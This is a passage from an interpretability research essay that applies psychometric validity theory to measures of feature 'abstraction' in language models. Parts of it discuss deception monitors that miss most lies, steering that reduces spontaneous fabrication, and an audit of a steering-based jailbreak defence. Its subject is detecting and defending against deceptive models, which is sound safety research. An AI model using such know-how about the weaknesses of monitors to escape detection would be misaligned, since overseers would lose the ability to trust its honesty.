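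The worst outcome of an audit is probably false reassurance. Someone who relied on the deception labels in *The Secret Agenda* would have missed most of the lies. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Features can also stop working when the type of text changes. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature that was identified from chats and failed to generalize to ordinary web text. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, but an active one can justify reading a transcript even if nobody is sure what the feature represents.

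A narrow or shallow feature can be the better choice for steering. Ying and colleagues found some directions that detected falsehoods across all the domains they tested and others that worked in only one. When they steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions, most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it. Directions for factual truth had an advantage on these questions, and the effects were small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a general direction that detects falsehoods well will also steer well.

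Luikham found a similar mismatch between positions in the text. At the last token of the prompt, a probe was barely better than chance at predicting whether the model was about to lie spontaneously, with a balanced accuracy of 53 percent. Yet steering with a direction from that token turned 86 percent of spontaneous fabrications into honest answers, compared with 35 percent for random directions, though the number of fabrications was small.

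A team that discarded every low-FNL feature from the jailbreak defence would have kept only the four content features, and the model would have resisted no more wrapped requests than it did without steering. Keeping the positional features would have preserved the defence, but it would have been wrong to describe them as detectors of harmful intent. That description might have led the team to expect the defence to work against any harmful request, when its success may depend on where the request appears in the prompt.

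## What evidence would validate a measure of abstraction?

Steering with the positional features worked, but that didn't make them detectors of harmful intent. Similarly, a score meant to measure abstraction might help a team choose good features without measuring abstraction, or measure it well without helping the team. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether a test's validity depends on its usefulness or on whether it measures what it is meant to measure. A measure of features would have to meet very different requirements under their different theories.

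### Four theories of validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to check a test when there is nothing definite to check it against. An employer who tests applicants by having them arrange blocks can find out whether high scorers do the job better. Nobody can check an anxiety test this way, because there is no independent record of how anxious people really are. Cronbach and Meehl proposed defining a construct like anxiety by its place in a nomological network, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things.

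In Cronbach and Meehl's example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Suppose further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely. Researchers can then interpret the test as a measure of anxiety, though Cronbach and Meehl insist that this interpretation can never be proved.

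Forty years later, Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of scores and the actions based on them, not to the test itself. A test can be too narrow, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. A test of surface invariance that used only English paraphrases would have this flaw. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which he calls construct-irrelevant variance. For example, a history test with difficult sentences partly measures reading. FNL would have this flaw if large gradients at the first token lowered some features' scores. Messick also counts the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but harm counts against a test only if it results from one of these two flaws.

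The psychologist Michael Kane made validation more like checking an argument. Researchers write down every step from a score to a decision, then look for evidence for each one. For a deception monitor, the steps might be: (1) a feature has a high abstraction score; (2) it would also score high on other texts; (3) a high score means the feature responds to meaning; (4) the feature will therefore be active when a model deceives somebody in an unfamiliar way; and (5) an alert justifies reading the transcript. Most of the evidence from studies of FNL is for the second step.

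Messick points out that Kane, in his example of a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or calculus, didn't examine whether the points should be added up, even though a good total can hide the lack of an essential skill. A composite abstraction score has the same weakness, because a feature with high contextual reach could score well despite failing every translation test.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler and stricter theory, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this condition because heat makes mercury expand. Ice cream sales don't measure temperature in the same way, however well they correlate with it. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute produces a score instead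 of how it relates to other attributes. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh) adds that whether a test measures an attribute depends on what "measures" means, which differs between theories of measurement.

### Could abstraction pass?

Cronbach and Meehl could accept abstraction as a construct on fairly modest evidence. They write that if the items in a test of dominance had low but consistent correlations, it could still be useful to describe people as more or less dominant. By this standard, the correlation of 0.27 between FNL and robustness to paraphrase is not too low, provided that it recurs in other models and in random samples of features. Two methods also don't have to apply to the same objects to measure the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, although no single procedure measures both. Cross-context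 alignment applies to distinctions and FNL applies to features, but they could still measure the same construct if a well-supported theory connected them.

However, everyone who uses the construct has to accept roughly the same network. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault and one who includes repressed hostility. The same evidence can convince the psychologist with the broader definition that a test is valid and the one with the narrower definition that it isn't. A high abstraction score for the Golden Gate Bridge feature would divide researchers in the same way, so they have to agree on a sense of "abstract" before they can validate a measure of it.

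Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put rough limits on a test's validity. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.60 with a relevant laboratory problem and at 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, which is irrelevant to creativity by definition. Squaring these correlations suggests that creativity accounts for at least 36 percent and at most 84 percent of the reliable variance in the scores. For FNL, we could treat robustness to paraphrase as relevant and ReasonScore, which is based on words typical of reasoning, as irrelevant. FNL's correlations with them, 0.27 and −0.21, would then put abstraction's share between 7 and 96 percent. Even the lower limit is tentative, because FNL and the paraphrase test might correlate for reasons unrelated to abstraction.

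A new measure can eventually become more trustworthy than the judgements it was first compared with. People originally judged heat by touch, and thermometers were credible because they roughly agreed with it. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and the kinetic theory of heat explained why they work. Defenders of FNL could hope that it will likewise prove more trustworthy than automatic labels where the two disagree. FNL does show some regularities that labels miss, since features with similar directions tend to have similar scores. But no theory yet explains FNL as the kinetic theory explained thermometers, and without one it is hard to tell whether FNL measures abstraction better than the labels do or measures something else.

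Under Borsboom and colleagues' theory, researchers must say what varies when one feature is more abstract than another. One candidate is the number of surface forms that a model combines into a single feature and treats alike. Researchers could test whether a measure tracks this by inventing a concept and training two small models on texts that mention it equally often. One model would always see the same word for the concept, while the other would see twenty different expressions. A measure that tracks this kind of abstraction should give the concept's feature a higher score in the second model. FNL might fail this test if each expression were a single word, because the feature would still depend on only one or two positions. That failure would be strong evidence that contextual reach and surface invariance are separate attributes.

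### From tests of people to tests of AI

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* compares these theories as foundations for AI benchmarks and recommends Cronbach and Meehl's. It argues that Borsboom's theory is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning instead of merely behaving as though it did, and that Messick and Kane offer too little help in working out what a benchmark measures. Psychologists' networks are often sparse because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs, but researchers can run any number of benchmarks on a model. Features are even easier to test this way, since a computer can calculate FNL and many other scores for the same hundred thousand features.

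The paper's objection to Borsboom's theory applies less to features than to capabilities, because researchers infer a capability from behaviour but can observe a feature's activation directly and change it. The paper considers whether interpretability could show that capabilities exist inside models, but says that most findings so far concern narrow things such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Even if a feature clearly exists, its level of abstraction might only be our summary of how it behaves in several tests.

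Using a theory made for people is also risky, because psychologists' theories of ability describe how scores vary among people, and abilities may be related differently in language models. The paper accepts this, but recommends starting from human theories because they keep words like "reasoning" close to their ordinary meaning. Keeping the ordinary meaning helps less with abstraction, because "abstract" ordinarily means low in concreteness, and concreteness depends on perception, which a text-only model lacks.

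Features also differ from people in ways that affect measurement. A feature depends on the dictionary, whereas people exist before anyone tests them. In most psychological tests everyone answers the same questions, but FNL scores each feature on the texts that activate it most. A difference between two features' scores could therefore come partly from their texts, for example if one is mostly active in contracts and the other in chats. Comparing features on texts that activate both would help, where such texts exist.

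These are reasons not to reuse human tests and theories uncritically, but the logic of validation still applies. Messick explicitly extends it to scores for objects, institutions and situations. Interpretability researchers who followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice would be doing more than many psychologists do. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use nomological networks to quantify validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

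### Five sources of evidence

The main American guide to testing is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the professional associations for educational research (AERA), psychology (APA) and educational measurement (NCME). *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) explains the five sources of evidence in its 2014 edition.

Evidence from content shows whether a test covers what it should. In one study, reading teachers rated how well each of 1,370 test questions matched its learning objective, and 73 percent received a median rating of at least 4 out of 6. Evidence from response processes shows how people arrive at their answers. Interviewers who asked Spanish and Dutch people about the importance of family found that the two groups' answers were not comparable, because the Spanish word "familia" includes distant relatives while the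 Dutch word "gezin" covers only the nuclear family.

Evidence from internal structure shows whether the parts of a test fit together as the theory predicts. For example, a test of computational thinking was supposed to measure several dimensions but seemed to measure only one. Evidence from relations to other variables includes convergent and discriminant validity. Among 178 students who took two sets of tests, the two reading scores correlated at 0.73 and the two mathematics scores at 0.67, but reading correlated with mathematics at only 0.45 to 0.50. The fifth source is the consequences of using the test.

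The table applies these sources to measures of features.

| Source | Test for a measure of features | Result that would count against it | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Experts list the changes it should cover and check that the rewritten texts keep their meaning | It omits important changes, or many rewritten texts alter the meaning | Native speakers checked the paraphrases in Karne's study |
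| Response processes | Remove the words that supposedly influence a feature | Removing other words lowers the activation just as much | Features with low FNL respond more to inserted words, but gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a word |
| Internal structure | Score the same features on several kinds of text or change | Each kind gives a different ranking, although the theory predicts one | FNL rankings correlate at 0.40 to 0.88 between corpora; in Karne's study, which layer is more stable depends on the change |
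| Relations to other variables | Compare several properties and methods in a multitrait-multimethod matrix | It correlates as highly with activation frequency as with measures of the same property | FNL correlates at 0.27 with robustness to paraphrase across 96 features |
| Consequences | Choose features by their scores and look for the causes of any harm | A flaw in the measure causes the harm | Steering experiments and the audit of a jailbreak defence |

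Response processes should be easier to study in features than in people. Psychologists rely on indirect evidence such as interviews and response times, but interpretability researchers can remove a word and see what happens. They can also look for flaws in the scoring formula. Cronbach and Meehl mention tests of empathy that scored people on how well they predicted a stranger's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended partly on how the test-takers saw people in general, so the scores couldn't be read as a measure of sensitivity to that particular stranger.

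Relations to other variables are harder to interpret when the results don't match expectations. If two measures disagree, either measure or the construct itself could be wrong. For features, the dictionary could also be at fault. Sharkey and colleagues describe interpretability as splitting a network into components, describing them and validating the descriptions. If validation fails, they advise improving either the descriptions or the way the network was split.

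Some psychologists would leave consequences out of the table. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that people use "validity" to mean both support for what a score means and support for how someone uses it, and that these two meanings are incompatible. Sireci and Benítez reply that evidence about meaning alone can't justify decisions based on scores, because those decisions affect people. Both points are useful here. If steering with high-FNL features makes a model worse at mathematics, that is a good reason not to steer with them, but little evidence about whether FNL measures contextual reach.

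### Reliability and measurement invariance

Messick lists the choice of tasks, occasions and raters as sources of measurement error. For features, the equivalents are the choice of texts, corpora and random seeds. Texts and corpora can be combined in one formula. Let $v_f$ be the variance between features in their long-run average scores, $v_c$ the variance from features shifting relative to one another between corpora, and $v_t$ the variance between texts in the same corpus. With $n_c$ corpora and $n_t$ texts in total, reliability is

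$$\frac{v_f}{v_f + v_c/n_c + v_t/n_t}$$

Suppose the three variances are 1, 0.5 and 3.2. With 32 texts from one corpus, the reliability is about 0.63. Using 320 texts from that corpus raises it only to 0.66, but splitting 32 texts evenly across four corpora raises it to 0.82. A researcher who wants a feature's general score should therefore add different kinds of text before adding more of the same kind. Low agreement between corpora counts against a measure of a fixed property, but the relational view of abstraction predicts it. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about stability in general: whether low stability is a fault depends on the theory.

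A second dictionary trained with a different random seed may not contain the feature at all. Researchers who compare scores between dictionaries should therefore report how many features had no match.

Measurement invariance requires more than a stable ranking. Let $\theta_i$ be the abstraction of feature $i$, and suppose that its score in group $g$, which could be a model, a layer or a dictionary, is

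$$x_{ig} = \tau_g + \lambda_g \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ig}$$

Here $\tau_g$ is the group's starting point, $\lambda_g$ is the size of its units and $\varepsilon_{ig}$ is error. Celsius and Kelvin have the same units but different starting points, so a rise of ten degrees means the same on both scales, but a reading of 300 doesn't. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both. Researchers need equal units to say that a feature in one model is further above that model's average than a feature in another model is above its own. They also need equal starting points to apply a threshold such as 4 bits to both models.

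Researchers can test for invariance by finding features that should have the same true value in both groups. Two dictionaries for the same layer often contain some nearly identical features, which should receive nearly identical scores. Two layers can share features that residual connections have carried forward unchanged. Matching features between models is harder, because two features might be active on exactly the same texts but be computed differently. If one model detects a single telling word and the other combines evidence from the whole passage, the features should have different FNL.

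A common shortcut is to rank features within each layer and compare their percentiles. This removes differences in starting points and units, but it also removes any real difference in abstraction between the layers. The top tenth of features in layer 2 and the top tenth in layer 13 would count as equally abstract, even if nearly all of layer 2's features responded to single words.

### Predictive gain over simpler scores

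A new measure should also predict something that easier-to-get information doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl observe that questions in a children's intelligence test should correlate with age, but that a question with a correlation of 0.95 would be suspect. A measure of abstraction that correlated at 0.95 with layer number would be equally suspect, because researchers could get almost the same information more quickly from the layer number.

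Suppose a team wants to predict how well features detect deception in new kinds of conversation. Let $r_{my}$ be the new measure's correlation with this outcome, $r_{sy}$ the simpler score's correlation with it, and $r_{ms}$ the correlation between the two scores. In a linear model, adding the new measure increases the share of variance explained by

$$\Delta R^2 = \frac{(r_{my} - r_{sy}\,r_{ms})^2}{1 - r_{ms}^2}$$

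Suppose the new measure correlates with the outcome at 0.40 and layer number correlates with it at 0.35. If the two predictors are uncorrelated, adding the new measure to layer number explains another 16 percentage points of the variance in the outcome. If they correlate at 0.70, it adds only about 5. Reporting only the correlation of 0.40 would make the measure look equally useful in both cases.

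Lin and colleagues computed FNL's correlations with the effect of inserted words separately for each layer, so depth can't explain them, but activation frequency still might. In Gemma, amplifying features chosen for low FNL also did more harm than amplifying features chosen for strong activations. A full test would control for frequency, typical activation strength, layer and position in the text, and would measure how much FNL improves prediction on features that weren't used to fit the model. It should also use an outcome that matters, such as transfer to new conversations, instead of another measure of abstraction.

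### Is prediction enough?

If a measure predicts the right outcome, a team may not care what it measures. Cronbach and Meehl agree that this is sometimes reasonable. An employer can use a block test without any theory of blocks, and a psychologist can use an anxiety test to predict sweating without mentioning anxiety. A score that identified features that were safe to steer with would be valuable for the same reason, and anyone could check it without settling what "abstract" means.

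Cronbach and Meehl contrast these cases with a counsellor, who has to predict how somebody will behave in situations that no study has covered. The counsellor can't look up the relevant correlation, so they have to rely on what psychologists know about anxiety in general.

Lee and colleagues give an example of how prediction can fail when conditions change. A model translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" has to be masculine or feminine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that leads to the masculine form could represent either "doctor" or "male". Both interpretations predict the neuron's activity perfectly in this data. The model is biased only if the neuron represents "doctor", and telling the two interpretations apart requires data with other combinations of gender and profession.

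The same could happen with a measure of abstraction. Suppose FNL predicts which features transfer to new conversations because most of the low-FNL features in one dictionary respond to punctuation. The prediction might then fail on speech transcripts without punctuation. To anticipate that failure, a team would need to know why FNL had worked, not just that it correlated with transfer.

A theory about a construct can also be wrong, and it may then create more confidence than a bare correlation would. Testing the prediction again under the new conditions is better than trusting either. This is often possible for steering, because a team can try the intervention, but it is much harder for deception by a future model, because there may be no examples known to be deceptive. Cronbach and Meehl quote similar advice about clinical tests, where it is often hard to find any criterion, even an imperfect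 one. The argument for needing a construct is therefore strongest when researchers are least able to check its predictions.

### Standards for interpretability claims

Several recent papers call for stricter scientific standards in interpretability research. Lee and colleagues want claims about models' internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says that a valid mechanistic explanation should concern the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, trace a chain of causes and make testable predictions. These conditions are close to Borsboom's. A network of correlations between measures of abstraction wouldn't meet them, though it could still support a useful score.

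Ayonrinde and Jaburi also recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves their fit to the data by more than it adds to their complexity. Explanations of disagreements between FNL and labels are currently easy to vary, because one can always blame the label. Researchers could avoid this by predicting results in advance, for example that at least 80 percent of low-FNL features with abstract labels will be inactive on paraphrases that avoid the usual word.

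Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should state the identification assumptions a causal claim depends on, meaning the conditions under which the evidence supports the proposed cause. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined had a section on these assumptions. Five used a validation metric, such as the effect of an intervention, to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three did so with some caveats.

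The sample was small and deliberately chosen. Two people then coded another 30 papers and found no such section either, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed one in the main text. They also agreed on how fully the assumptions had been disclosed in only 57 percent of papers. The audits are therefore weak evidence of how common the problem is, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the numbers.

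The claim that steering with certain features works because they are abstract assumes that the features don't also differ from the comparison group in frequency or typical activation strength, and that steering changes only what the features represent. Matching the two groups on frequency and strength would test the first assumption. Steering with a random direction of the same size, as in the audit of the jailbreak defence, helps test the second by showing how much of the effect comes from changing the activations by that amount in any direction.

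### How much evidence each use needs

Sireci and Benítez emphasize that a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. The same applies to measures of features. How much evidence a measure needs should depend on what happens if it is wrong.

A researcher who is exploring a dictionary needs the least evidence. A score that is quick to compute and reasonably reliable within that dictionary is enough for choosing which features to look at first, because a poor choice wastes only a few minutes. The score doesn't have to be comparable between models. The researcher should still report "an FNL of 5 bits" instead of "an abstract feature", so that readers don't take the score as a finding that the feature is abstract.

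A team that uses the measure to choose features for steering needs evidence of predictive gain. On new prompts, features chosen by the measure should produce the outcome the team wants more effectively, or with fewer side effects, than features chosen at random, by frequency or by activation strength. The team doesn't need a theory of abstraction if it tests the intervention on the model it intends to steer. If it borrows a threshold from another model, it also needs evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the same score indicates the same level of abstraction in both models.

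A claim that a model is safe requires much more evidence. Suppose a developer argues that a model isn't deceiving its users because a deception feature is inactive, and that the feature can be trusted because it scores high on abstraction. The developer would need to support the measure with evidence from all five sources, show that results hold across corpora and dictionaries, and show that abstraction scores are related to how well features work in unfamiliar conditions. Other researchers should be able to reproduce these results.

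The feature would also need direct tests. If it is active in all of 300 independently sampled cases of deception, we can be 95 percent confident that it misses no more than about 1 percent of such cases. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. Both figures apply only to the kinds of deception in the sample. A high abstraction score could make it more plausible that the feature would also be active in other kinds, but only if the measure has been validated for this purpose. Without that validation, the score shouldn't make anyone more confident that the model is honest.
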